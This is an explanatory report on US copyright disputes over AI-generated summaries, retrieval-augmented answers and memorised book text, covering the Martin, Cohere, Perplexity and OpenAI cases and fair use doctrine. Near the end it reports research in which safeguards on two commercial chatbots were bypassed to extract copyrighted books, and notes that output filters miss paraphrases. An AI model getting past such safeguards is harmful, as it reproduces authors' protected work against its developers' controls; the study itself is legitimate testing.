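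Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, attacked the decision in a blog post titled *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*. He compared ChatGPT's summary with Wikipedia's plot summary of *A Game of Thrones*, which covers much the same events and is longer, at about 800 words. If one infringes, it is hard to see why the other does not, and thousands of Wikipedia articles contain similar summaries. He called the ruling "a fundamental assault on the idea, expression, distinction" in fiction. He was also surprised that Stein had compared ChatGPT's output to the *Twin Peaks* guide and the KinderGuides, which were whole books.

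Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs* took the argument further, reasoning that if summarising a plot infringes unless fair use excuses it, then a child's book report is presumptively illegal, and so is telling a friend what happened in a film. Techdirt saw little comfort in fair use, because winning with that defence can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

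Some of this overstates the ruling. Techdirt began by reporting that a judge had found the summaries "very likely infringing", but that phrase is Sag's description of what the opinion suggests. Judge Stein held that a jury could find infringement, and he took no position on fair use. People were never at risk of infringing by describing a film to a friend, because talking does not make a copy and a private conversation is not a public performance.

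The best defense of a written book report is fair use, which protects it easily. The pupil earns nothing from the report, criticism and teaching are among the fair use purposes listed in the Copyright Act, and the report does not replace the novel for readers. Wikipedia's summaries contain less criticism, but they are non-commercial and form part of articles about the books. The threat is not new either. The *Twin Peaks* decision has been binding in New York since 1993, and Wikipedia has accumulated many plot summaries since then.

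This reply does not fully answer Techdirt's point about cost. A writer who can show at the start of a case that a summary took nothing protected may get it dismissed cheaply, whereas a fair use defence often needs evidence. Writers therefore need to know how much plot a summary can include before it takes protected expression, and Stein's opinion offers little guidance on that.

Older copyright law provides a way to analyze such summaries. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), Judge Learned Hand compared two comedies about the children of Jewish and Irish families who marry against their fathers' wishes. He pointed out that anyone can describe a play at many levels of detail, from a full account of every incident to a bare statement of what it is about. At some point, the description no longer contains the author's expression, only ideas. The two comedies had only ideas in common. Hand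 did not think anyone could ever fix a general boundary between ideas and expression.

For Martin's novel, "noble families fight over a throne" is plainly an idea, while a chapter-by-chapter retelling with each discovery and betrayal in order is plainly expression. The statement that Ned Stark learns the truth about the queen's children and is beheaded for it is somewhere in between. ChatGPT's summary contained perhaps a few dozen such statements. A jury could reasonably call that either the developed plot or an outline. This supports Stein's decision to let the claim continue, but not his remark that an observer could "easily" find similarity.

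OpenAI (2026) made a version of Sag's argument in its summary judgment brief. It called the summaries "short, high-level factual recitations of the plot", no different from the free ones on Wikipedia and Goodreads, and pointed out that Martin's website links to sites with chapter-by-chapter summaries of some of his books. "Factual" is the wrong word after *Castle Rock*. The point about the links is better, and recalls the *Rasselas* case, but it fits better in an argument about market harm. An author who tolerates fan sites still has the right to object to a company's summaries.

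Stein may not settle the matter soon. In their own motion, Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026), the authors seek rulings on the downloading of their books, on training and on the transfer of copies between companies. OpenAI says in a footnote that any claim about a particular output would need its own analysis, and that the court can rule on training without that analysis. Both sides had finished their briefs by 24 November 2026, but the court had not yet set a hearing, according to Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). By then Stein had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, as Hendrix reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). One is from Sag, who supports neither party but argues that training is fair use, which the court could accept even if it rejected his argument about summaries.

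### The news publishers' case against Cohere

Two and a half weeks after the Martin ruling, Judge McMahon decided a similar motion in a case about news. Fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast, *The Atlantic*, *The Guardian* and *Forbes*, had sued the Canadian AI company Cohere in February 2025. According to Miller Johnson's *Déjà Sue* (2025), they alleged that its Command models reproduced their articles, including some behind paywalls, and produced "substitutive summaries", their term for summaries that followed an article's language and structure so closely that readers would not need the article.

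The publishers' claim depended on that closeness. As *Comline* showed, a summary can satisfy readers completely without taking anything the publisher owns.

Cohere asked McMahon to dismiss the direct infringement claim only as it applied to these summaries. It argued that Command put facts into new sentences, and that any expression it repeated was too little to matter. The News/Media Alliance, the publishers' trade body, noted that Cohere had not challenged the claims over training or crawling websites for real-time answers.

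The publishers had supplied 75 examples over 125 pages. ChatGPT Is Eating the World describes 50 of them as verbatim copies of articles and the other 25 as mixing verbatim copying with close paraphrase. On 13 November 2025, McMahon wrote that the examples "belied" Cohere's claim that only facts were the same, because they showed Command copying whole paragraphs. She found that the publishers had adequately alleged similarity in both quantity and quality.

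The same blog said that Cohere's argument looked "almost frivolous" next to the exhibit, unless Cohere meant only the summaries that did not repeat the articles. McMahon did not read the argument as limited to those summaries, so we cannot tell from her decision how she would have ruled on 75 paraphrases with no copied paragraphs. Ervin Cohen & Jessup, however, read the opinion as accepting that an output can infringe by following an article's phrasing, structure and style, with no minimum percentage of copied text. That reading is consistent with *Comline*.

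Stein's April 2025 ruling for OpenAI is compatible with this result because it concerned bare lists of facts. McMahon followed the same opinion in rejecting a separate objection from Cohere, that only the publishers' investigators had obtained the outputs and had broken its terms of service to do so. Stein had rejected a similar objection at the same stage. McMahon went further by not requiring the publishers to allege, as the *Times* had, that instances of users infringing were "widely publicized".

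Since then, the parties have been gathering evidence. Weld (2026), in *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*, reported that in June a magistrate judge ordered the publishers to hand over their rules for using AI in their own newsrooms. The court could next rule on the summaries when it considers the summary judgment motions due in December. Cohere could then ask the court to judge the paraphrases separately from the verbatim copies.

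### Fiction, fact and closeness

Neither of two possible explanations for these results fits every case. The first is that summaries of fiction infringe and summaries of news do not. The second is that a summary infringes if it stays close to the original's structure and wording.

| Copy | Original | Followed its structure? | Repeated its wording? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Twin Peaks* guide | Fiction | Yes | In places | Infringed |
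| *Seinfeld* quiz | Fiction | No | Rarely | Infringed |
| KinderGuides | Fiction | Yes | Little | Infringed |
| ChatGPT's *Game of Thrones* summary | Fiction | In outline | Little | Claim continues |
| ChatGPT's sequel outline | Fiction | No | Little | Claim continues |
| 20 of Comline's abstracts | News | Yes | In close translation | Infringed |
| Comline's Exhibit 12E | News | No | No | Did not infringe |
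| ChatGPT's summaries of CIR's articles | News | No | No | Claim dismissed |
| Command's outputs | News | Yes | Often | Claim continues |

Comline and Cohere show that news summaries are not always safe. How closely a summary follows the original explains all four news results, but it doesn't explain the fiction cases. The *Seinfeld* quiz infringed even though it split the episodes into fragments and rearranged them. ChatGPT's sequel outline put Martin's characters and world into a new plot.

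A better explanation is that courts look for what the author created. In a news story, that is mostly the wording, structure and emphasis, so a summary has to stay close to the article to take much of it. A novelist also invents the characters and events, which a summary can take even if it rewords and reorders everything. Similarly, experts told Law360 in July 2026 that news publishers must show either that chatbots use their prose and not just their facts, or that AI is diluting the market for human journalism.

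A summary of fiction can still avoid infringement, because the amount of detail also matters. A two-sentence description of a novel takes only an idea, and Stein left open whether the authors' less detailed examples took more than that. A summary of a news story does not infringe merely because it is detailed.

Histories, biographies and memoirs are the hardest works to classify because they tell true stories but are written as carefully as novels. In *Hoehling v. Universal City Studios* (1980), the Second Circuit let a film use a historian's theory that a crew member had sabotaged the airship *Hindenburg*, because an author who presents an interpretation as history cannot own it, even if it is speculative. A chatbot that explains a biographer's theory should therefore be fairly safe. Following the biography chapter by chapter, with the same scenes chosen for the same effect, would be closer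 to what Comline's translators did. The authors suing OpenAI include writers of history and biography, but both outputs that Stein analysed were about Martin's novels.

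## Whether the fair use reasoning for snippets extends to AI summaries

An AI company may need the fair use defence for two kinds of copying. The summary itself may copy enough of an author's expression to infringe. A RAG system also usually copies the pages it fetches to write the summary, often in full, even if the result is a non-infringing list of facts. Courts have begun to rule on when a summary is too similar to its source. But Diab (2026) pointed out in *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries* that no court had decided whether a summary that is too similar could still be fair use, and none appears to have done so since.

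The obvious precedent for the companies is Google Books. Applied to summaries, Judge Leval's reasoning would go roughly like this:

1. The system copies works for a different purpose from their authors'.
2. It shows the public little of the authors' expression.
3. What it shows does not replace the originals.
4. If some readers stay away because they only wanted a fact, copyright law does not count that as harm.

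The fair use argument is strongest for AI summaries that take only facts from their sources. The text of those summaries does not infringe copyright anyway, so the defence matters mainly for the copies made while producing them. The defence is more necessary for summaries that also take a source's expression, but its conditions are harder to meet.

### Is the purpose different?

Google's book search told people which books used a word, with enough context to decide whether a book was worth finding. An AI summary usually tells them what the source says. This is the main objection to RAG from the news publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft. According to PayAuthors, they argue that copying articles to "ground" a chatbot's answers, or supply the material for them, has the same purpose as the articles, delivering news to readers. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million-article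 copyright case* (2026) reports that the publishers also cite Microsoft's lead counsel, who said the advantage of chatbots is that they answer a question instead of returning links to look through.

The U.S. Copyright Office took a similar view in its May 2025 report on AI training. It wrote that RAG is "less likely to be transformative" when it produces summaries or abridged versions of the works it retrieves, "as opposed to hyperlinks". As Diab notes, the Office cited *Meltwater*, *Comline* and the KinderGuides case. But it also called transformativeness "a matter of degree" that depends on what a system does and how the company deploys it, so companies can still argue that their summaries are transformative. The report came out as a pre-publication version, discusses summaries only briefly and does not bind courts.

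#### What *Warhol* changed

The Supreme Court's decision in *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023) made this premise harder to establish. Lynn Goldsmith had licensed her photograph of Prince to *Vanity Fair* in 1984 as a reference for a single illustration, but Andy Warhol used it for a series of images. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed one of them to Condé Nast for $10,000, and Goldsmith received nothing.

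Before *Warhol*, a copier could often win the first factor by showing that the new work had a new meaning or message. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Warhol's image and the photograph it was based on were both portraits of Prince that magazines could use to illustrate stories about him, so they served much the same purpose. The Court treated a difference in purpose as a matter of degree, to be weighed against the commercial nature of the use. If the purposes are close and the use is commercial, the copier needs some particular justification for taking that work. The Court also worried that a loose idea of transformation would override the author's right to control derivative works, which include abridgments.

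None of this much weakens the fair use argument for Google's snippets, because Leval had already asked why Google needed to copy the books, and the Supreme Court cited his opinion with approval. But AI summaries look more like the magazine portraits, because a reader may want the article and the summary for the same reason. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, goes further, arguing in its brief in the OpenAI case that *Warhol* significantly undermines the fair use decisions the AI companies cite, and that the Google Books case is different from theirs anyway.

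The publishers also argue that OpenAI and Microsoft lacked the required justification, because the companies' own experts admit that the models did not need news content to generalise. This argument is about training. A RAG system does need recent articles to answer questions about recent events, but it needs them for the news they report, which is also why people read newspapers.

#### The tool as a whole

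The best reply comes from Diab, who argues that the product automates research and that a summary is only one step in it. Someone who reads an AI answer can ask for a simpler explanation, compare several sources or move on to a related subject. Diab compares the product to the video recorder in the Supreme Court's 1984 *Sony* decision, which people could use to infringe copyright but which also had substantial lawful uses.

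*Sony* is only partly comparable, because its point about lawful uses concerned whether a manufacturer was liable for what its customers recorded, whereas an AI company's own system fetches the pages and writes the answer. *Warhol* also requires courts to examine the particular use the plaintiff complains about, so a product's other features may not excuse a close paraphrase of one article. Diab's argument is stronger for answers that combine sources. For example, an answer that sets out how five newspapers disagree about an event gives the reader something none of the five supplied.

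### How much expression does a summary show?

In its motion against the news publishers, OpenAI said the publishers' experts had used more than 250 million prompts to obtain parts of fewer than 2.6 per cent of the articles, and had extracted on average less than 4.4 per cent of the text of those articles. PPC Land reports that OpenAI compared these results with the 16 per cent that researchers recovered in the Google Books case.

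The figures are low, but they measure repeated words, so they would not reflect close paraphrasing like that in Comline's abstracts, or the copying of a novel's plot and characters.

Google's limits were also built into its software, whereas a chatbot user who wants more detail can ask for it. AI developers can set limits of their own. Dunning and Bepko (2026), in *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, explain that the Copyright Office thought the third factor could favour a developer if its copying was transformative and effective guardrails kept most protected material out of the outputs.

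A deeper objection to extending the reasoning to AI summaries is that a summary is coherent. Judge Leval was untroubled that researchers had retrieved 16 per cent of a book's text through snippet searches, because it came in scattered fragments that were little use for reading. A good summary picks out the main points and puts them in a sensible order, which snippet view could not do.

The companies can answer that a summary can be coherent without using the reporter's expression. Under *Comline*, a clear account of an article's most important facts may still show none of the reporter's protected work. This answer is convincing if the summary gives a fresh account of the facts, but it fails if the summary is coherent because it borrows the reporter's structure.

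### Do people still visit the source?

The best evidence on this premise concerns Google's AI Overviews. In July 2025, the Pew Research Center published an analysis of searches made that March by 900 US adults who had agreed to share their browsing data. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to results pages with an AI summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one.

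Pew, however, compared different searches. Google may be more likely to show a summary when someone asks a simple question, and that person might not have clicked on anything even without one. *New Research*, a study by Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, has a similar problem. It compared 150,000 search terms that had AI Overviews with 150,000 that did not, between December 2023 and December 2025, and put the loss of clicks at 58 per cent.

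Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided the problem by running an experiment. They recruited 1,065 US desktop users of Google and Chrome to install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension left Google unchanged for one randomly chosen group. For another, it removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. It sent a smaller group to Google's conversational AI Mode, but so many of them dropped out or got around the extension that those results are only suggestive.

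Overviews appeared in about 42 per cent of searches. On those searches, people who could see the Overview clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results per search, about 38 per cent fewer than the 0.61 for people whose Overviews the extension had hidden. They were also a third more likely not to click on anything. On searches that did not trigger an Overview, the two groups behaved alike, which suggests that the Overviews caused the difference.

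The researchers later revised the fall in clicks to 39.8 per cent. Agarwal and Sen write that links inside the Overviews made up for little of this loss, accounting for about 8 per cent of all clicks. People who clicked through stayed no longer on the sites than the other group did, although Google has claimed that the visits it does send are of higher quality. People who saw Overviews also did not report a better search experience.

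This is much better evidence of substitution than the courts had in the snippet cases, where Judge Leval relied on how snippet view worked and Judge Cote had only incomplete data on click rates. But the participants were paid volunteers on desktop computers, and two weeks is too short to show whether people's habits change.

The evidence about chatbots is more limited and comes mostly from the two sides of the OpenAI case. OpenAI's economist, Avi Goldfarb, found that people who took up ChatGPT visited the publishers' websites no less than before. The publishers cite internal Microsoft data showing that people clicked through less from Copilot than from ordinary Bing searches, but the figures are redacted in the public version of their brief. Both could be right, since Goldfarb measured people's overall visits, while the Microsoft data cover clicks from a particular product.

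PPC Land reports that the publishers' brief cites figures from the head of Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for many websites. By that account, Google crawled two pages for every visitor it sent to a website in 2015 and 18 in June 2025, while OpenAI crawled 1,500. But a company may crawl for reasons other than answering questions, so the ratio is weak evidence of how many readers its answers keep away.

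### Do losses from facts count?

A missing click does not show what the reader wanted. Someone who searches for an election result and leaves after reading the Overview is like Leval's student with the question about Roosevelt's polio. The loss is different if the Overview gave a reporter's expression to someone who would otherwise have read the reporter's account of the election. The experiment counts both readers in the same way, and Agarwal and Sen say that it does not establish substantial similarity or decide whether a use is fair.

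The lack of data on what people do after they read an AI answer may hurt the AI companies more than the publishers, because a defendant has to prove fair use. Meltwater's failure to produce better data hurt its defense, and the news publishers argue that OpenAI and Microsoft have the same burden. Google and OpenAI can also collect this data far more easily than a newspaper can.

The strongest objection to the premise about facts is scale. Leval had only "some loss of sales" in mind, but a service that cuts clicks by more than a third on two-fifths of searches could take away the income that pays for reporting. Copyhype's *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026) argues that courts should not count AI's benefits while ignoring what society loses if the sources of information grow weaker. Its example is Wikipedia, which chatbots draw on and compete with.

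The reply is that a larger loss still has the same cause, and under *Feist* the work of gathering facts earns no copyright in them. If chatbots make reporting unprofitable, Congress could create a new right or require payment. If a judge did so through the fourth fair use factor, publishers would gain some control over facts that copyright deliberately leaves free. Leval's reasoning therefore still holds as law, though it does not help newspapers that are losing readers.

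#### Market dilution

Another theory of harm, market dilution, would not depend on the facts premise. Under this theory, an AI model can harm authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if none of those works copies anything protected. Judge Vince Chhabria described the theory in *Kadrey v. Meta* in June 2025, but the plaintiffs lost because they had no evidence for it. The Copyright Office had endorsed a similar idea the month before, while admitting that this was "uncharted territory".

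The news publishers are now trying to supply the evidence. They calculate that generating a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's published prices. They also say that a company called Prism News runs 200 AI-generated publications with four employees. Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus*, reports that in October Judge Stein struck out a different piece of evidence, a study suggesting that AI books were displacing human ones. OpenAI had requested this, saying that the study's author failed to disclose a funding conflict. The author denies there was one, but the plaintiffs did not oppose the request.

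Judge William Alsup rejected the theory in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, two days before Chhabria's ruling. He thought copyright does not protect authors from competition by non-infringing works, just as it does not let them object to schools that teach children to write. Matthew Sag makes a related criticism in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026). He considers copyright a poor fit for a speculative harm to authors collectively, because it gives each author rights in particular works. He accepts, however, that "indirect expressive substitution" might count in some circumstances.

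Dilution is hard to reconcile with Google Books. If an author cannot complain about losing a reader to a fact taken from the author's own book, it is odd to let the author complain about losing one to an unrelated article. Leval wrote another fair use opinion in 2025, *Romanova v. Amilus*, and Dunning and Bepko note that it defines market harm in terms of making the original's protected expression available to the public. Both opinions bind Stein. Dilution also matters less for summaries than for training, because a publisher who objects to a summary can point to the article it competes with.

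### Three summaries

#### An AI Overview of several news pages

Suppose three local news sites report the closure of a swimming pool. Someone asks Google what happened, and the AI Overview gives the vote and the repair cost from one site, a campaigner's objection from another and the nearest alternative pool from the third. The overview uses its own wording and order, and links to all three sites.

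The Overview takes no protected expression, so Google needs no defence for its text, but it would still have to justify copying the pages. Diab argues that US courts have consistently allowed copying that the public does not see when the public output did not substantially reproduce protected expression, as in *HathiTrust*, Google Books and a case about software that checks student essays for plagiarism. The publishers can object that those services gave people information about the works, whereas the Overview answers the question the articles were written to answer. Google probably has the better argument, because Leval's reasoning about the polio date applies to direct answers as well as snippets.

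The result could change if the Overview drew mainly on one site and followed its article closely. Its purpose would then be much the same as the article's, and the click studies suggest that many readers would not click through to the original. Links to the other two sites would not help Google, because each article has its own copyright. Unlike Meltwater, which charged for its reports, Google does not charge for Overviews, but its search service is commercial, and a free substitute can displace an original just as well as a paid one.

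#### A chatbot's plot summary of a novel

A 580-word summary of *A Game of Thrones* is unlikely to replace George R.R. Martin's novel for many readers. It may help someone choose a book, or remember what happened before they start the sequel. The best fair use argument for such a summary is that both uses resemble Leval's idea of giving information about a book.

But the premise about facts does not apply, because Martin invented the events. The summary conveys some of what he created, and readers may want it for that reason. The publisher of the *Twin Peaks* guide lost on fair use even though the guide contained some commentary, and a chatbot often adds none. Under *Castle Rock*, Martin could also claim the market for companion books.

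How the court describes the use may therefore decide the case. A paragraph that helps people identify a novel should be fair use. A chapter-by-chapter retelling with every twist would resemble the *Twin Peaks* guide, which was held not to be fair use even though readers could not mistake it for the original. Martin's example falls between the two, and is easier to defend than the guide because it causes no obvious loss of sales.

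#### A document the user supplied

A user who uploads a report and asks for a summary already has the original. If they bought it, the author has made the sale, and a private summary resembles a reader's own notes. *Sony* gives this use some support, because the Supreme Court allowed people to record television programmes at home to watch later.

The publisher's best precedent is *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which the Second Circuit ruled against an oil company whose scientist had photocopied journal articles for his files. Texaco subscribed to the journal, but it could have bought more copies or a licence to photocopy. A company that summarises thousands of articles for its staff might face the same argument if publishers sell licences for that use. But the scientist had kept complete copies, and a short summary of an article's facts would replace much less of the original.

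The defence would also be weaker if the user had taken the document from behind a paywall or from a pirate site, since the summary might then replace a purchase. An AI company might also be unable to rely on its customers' fair use, as the copyshop cases show. Even so, this use usually affects the author's market the least of the three. No US court appears to have ruled on it.

### The arguments before Judge Stein

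The first ruling on fetched pages could come in the consolidated OpenAI cases. The parties and outsiders disagree about training, and some of them also treat fetching as a separate issue, as the table shows.

| | Is training fair use? | Is fetching pages to answer questions fair use? |
|---|---|---|
| News publishers | No | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Seeks judgment on all claims against it |
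| US government | Yes | Leaves outputs aside |
| Sag | Yes | Would judge outputs under realistic conditions |
| Wikimedia Foundation | Probably | Probably not, if the answer reproduces the pages |

OpenAI's argument about fetching depends on how ChatGPT's browsing feature, Browse, works. ChatGPT turns the user's question into a search query and sends it to Bing, which returns links and short snippets. ChatGPT then selects which pages to request and uses facts from them to write an answer with links. According to PPC Land, OpenAI says that in more than 96 per cent of the instances where the publishers allege an infringing copy, Browse received only Bing's snippets and never requested the page.

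If that figure is right, most of the alleged copying involved much less text than a full article. Even so, the snippets may be harder to defend as fair use than Google's were. Leval approved Google's snippets because they helped people find books, whereas ChatGPT uses Bing's snippets to write an answer.

The publishers have asked for judgment on grounding and outputs against Microsoft only. They say the issue is not ready for decision against OpenAI until Stein resolves their request for sanctions. In *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), they accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of output logs and ask the court to find that the logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" use of their articles in answers. A ruling on the publishers' motion for judgment might therefore cover Copilot and leave ChatGPT for later, although OpenAI has itself asked for a ruling on Browse.

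The US government's statement, filed in early September 2026, addresses the narrower question of whether training AI on copyrighted text is fair use. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* describes the statement as apparently the government's first direct intervention in the AI training cases. The government calls such training, considered on its own, a highly transformative fair use, and distinguishes it from using AI to generate outputs. Stein could therefore accept the whole statement without deciding anything about summaries. Sag agrees with most of the statement, but not all of it.

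Sag's own brief is more directly relevant to AI answers. He argues that copying is transformative if it does not communicate the author's original expression to a new audience, and that courts should test this by looking at outputs under realistic conditions. That test would favour OpenAI if ordinary users rarely receive protected text, but would count against a company whose ordinary answers contain it.

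The Wikimedia Foundation would let companies train on copied pages, and argues that copyright law should not treat scraping a website, by itself, as a "use". But it thinks that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers is probably not fair use. *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse its text if they give credit and keep it under the same open licence. If reproducing the text were fair use, a chatbot's operator could ignore those conditions.

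The foundation's distinction follows Google Books fairly closely, because under both, copying that readers never see is excusable, but what they are shown needs close scrutiny. The distinction is less relevant to an answer that takes only facts from Wikipedia, since a licence to use text does not give anyone control over facts.

By Albanese's count, 26 of the 52 outside briefs that arrived by the October deadline supported the plaintiffs, 18 supported OpenAI and Microsoft, and eight were neutral. Stein had not ruled by late November 2026.

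### The suits against Perplexity and Google

Perplexity sells an "answer engine" that searches the web and writes a reply with links, so the suits against it concern RAG more directly than the OpenAI cases do. The *New York Post* and Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, sued in October 2024. Encyclopaedia Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster followed in September 2025, and the *New York Times* in December 2025.

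Dow Jones and Britannica similarly claim that Perplexity copies their work to supply its RAG system, reproduces much of it in answers and draws readers away from their sites. They also claim that it damages their trademarks by attributing invented statements to them.

Diab reconstructs Perplexity's defence from its blog posts. The company says that it fetches a page only when a user asks for something specific, and does not store the page or train on it. It also says that its answers use "publicly reported facts", that any excerpts are limited, and that the publishers engineered the examples of extensive copying. Fetching a page for a user probably still involves copying it, as Diab notes, so fetching only on request and not storing the page may reduce the amount of copying without removing the need for a defence.

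Diab thinks Perplexity has weakened its fair use defence by promoting its service as a substitute for visiting the original sources. That is a problem, as it was for Meltwater. He also counts Perplexity's revenue-sharing programme for publishers against it, but this is less persuasive because a company may pay to secure reliable access or avoid a lawsuit without believing that the law requires it to.

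CNN has sued Perplexity too. In August 2026, Perplexity asked the judge to narrow that case, arguing that it cannot be liable for automated responses to users' prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*. That defence concerns who did the copying, so the judge could accept or reject it without ruling on fair use. In July, another Manhattan judge let most of Reddit's case against SerpApi continue. Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reports that Reddit accuses SerpApi of illegally scraping its content to sell to Perplexity, so that decision concerns how Perplexity's supplier obtained the material. No court appears to have decided whether Perplexity's answers are fair use.

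The education company Chegg and Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, brought better-known lawsuits over Google's AI Overviews, but under antitrust law. They argued in effect that Google was abusing its power over search. Judge Amit Mehta ruled for Google at the end of September 2026. Rao (2026) reports in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* that Mehta observed that the claims relied on an "expectation" about how Google would behave, without any formal agreement. Mehta did not decide whether Overviews infringe copyright, so the ruling gives Google no precedent on fair use.

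No US copyright suit appears to target AI Overviews specifically. The closest is a case that Hachette, Cengage, Elsevier and the novelist Scott Turow filed against Google in New York in July 2026. It mainly concerns Google's use of books and articles to build its Gemini models, but MediaPost's *Hachette, Elsevier Sue Google* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also accuse Google of competing with them through detailed summaries. Because their works include novels, textbooks and scientific papers, a court ruling on the summaries would have to consider both invented plots and facts, which anyone may repeat.

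## How often AI systems reproduce their sources word for word, and who is liable

Judge Leval accepted Google's snippets partly because weeks of searching had recovered less than 16 per cent of any book, and only in scattered fragments. AI companies similarly argue that their systems rarely give users much of anyone's text. Researchers tested this claim on books in 2025, and the results varied greatly between books and between models.

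### Memorised text and fetched text

A language model learns only general patterns from most of the documents in its training data, but it learns some so exactly that, given the first few words, it can reproduce the rest. Researchers call this memorisation. They do not fully understand why models memorise some texts and not others, but repetition is part of the explanation. Quotations and copies of a famous book appear all over the internet, so a model may train on the same sentences many times.

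A RAG system can copy text that its model never memorised. The fetched page is part of the model's input, so the answer can repeat a sentence that a newspaper published that morning. According to an April 2025 opinion of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, the newspaper publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft allege both that ChatGPT repeats articles it memorised in training and that answers based on Bing searches contain "extensive paraphrases and direct quotes".

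A long passage reproduced from memory is strong evidence that the text was in the model's training data, but a passage copied from a fetched page shows only that the system had access to that page.

### Books inside open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets researchers run the models themselves and see the probability of every possible next token. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 of these open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated on file-sharing networks and that several developers used for training. The researchers picked half the books at random. The other half included bestsellers, obscure titles and books by the authors suing Meta.

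For each book, they took a passage of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Then they moved ten characters forward and repeated the calculation, all the way to the end. *The Great Gatsby* alone produced about 27,000 overlapping passages. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

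p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

A model that gave every correct token in a 50-token passage a 90 per cent chance would reproduce the whole passage only about once in 200 attempts. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if the model had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of reproducing it. Text that a model has never seen scores far below even this low threshold. When the researchers tested the Llama models on a novel published in 2025, after the models had finished training, no passage reached a probability of one in a thousand trillion, apart from the copyright notice and some familiar quotations.

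Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table shows the share of two books that three models would complete word for word with at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
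|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Average memorisation rates hide large differences between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from Books3. AI companies rely on low figures like that when they call memorisation a rare bug, but a low average doesn't help an author whose whole book is in the model. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly perfect copy of the entire book.

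Cooper and colleagues think their findings create problems for both AI developers and authors. A court could treat a model that contains a book as an infringing copy, as a German court did in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, and might even order the developer to destroy it. But authors often sue as a class, which requires their claims to have a lot in common, and this may be hard to show because memorisation varies greatly from book to book.

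### Books from commercial systems

Commercial AI services add safeguards against this kind of copying. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these services in August and September 2025 on thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright. They gave each system a short piece of a book's opening, asked it to continue the text, and kept asking for as long as it complied. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without the researchers having to bypass any safeguards, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers had bypassed theirs.

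They scored the results strictly, counting only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered:

- 95.8 per cent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet
- 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro
- 70.3 per cent from Grok 3
- 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter.

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the systems, because each comes from a single run and the settings differed. They mostly chose books that Llama was known to have memorised, but most runs still recovered 10 per cent of the book or less. Claude produced nearly all of four books, two of them out of copyright. None of the systems could continue a novel published at the end of July 2025.

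One of the thirteen books was *A Game of Thrones*. The longest passage of the book that the researchers obtained was 1,091 words from Claude, 836 from Grok and 138 from Gemini. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced no passage long enough to count. But George R.R. Martin's claim concerns ChatGPT's plot summary, which a test for matching words would miss.

These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about their successors. The tests also covered only memorised books, so they don't measure how often a chatbot copies from a page it has just fetched.

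### Output filters and Google's snippet limits

Developers can reduce copying by removing duplicate documents from the training data and training the model to refuse requests for long passages. They can also add an output filter, which is separate software that blocks an answer or cuts it off if too long a stretch of it matches a protected text. GitHub's coding assistant has an optional filter that checks its suggestions and the surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, against public code. In a RAG system, the developer can limit how much an answer quotes from any one page.

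These measures have the same purpose as the strips and withheld pages in Google Books but are less dependable. No search could make Google show a withheld page, whereas Ahmed and colleagues got past two companies' safeguards. A filter that looks for matching words will also let through close paraphrases and plot summaries.

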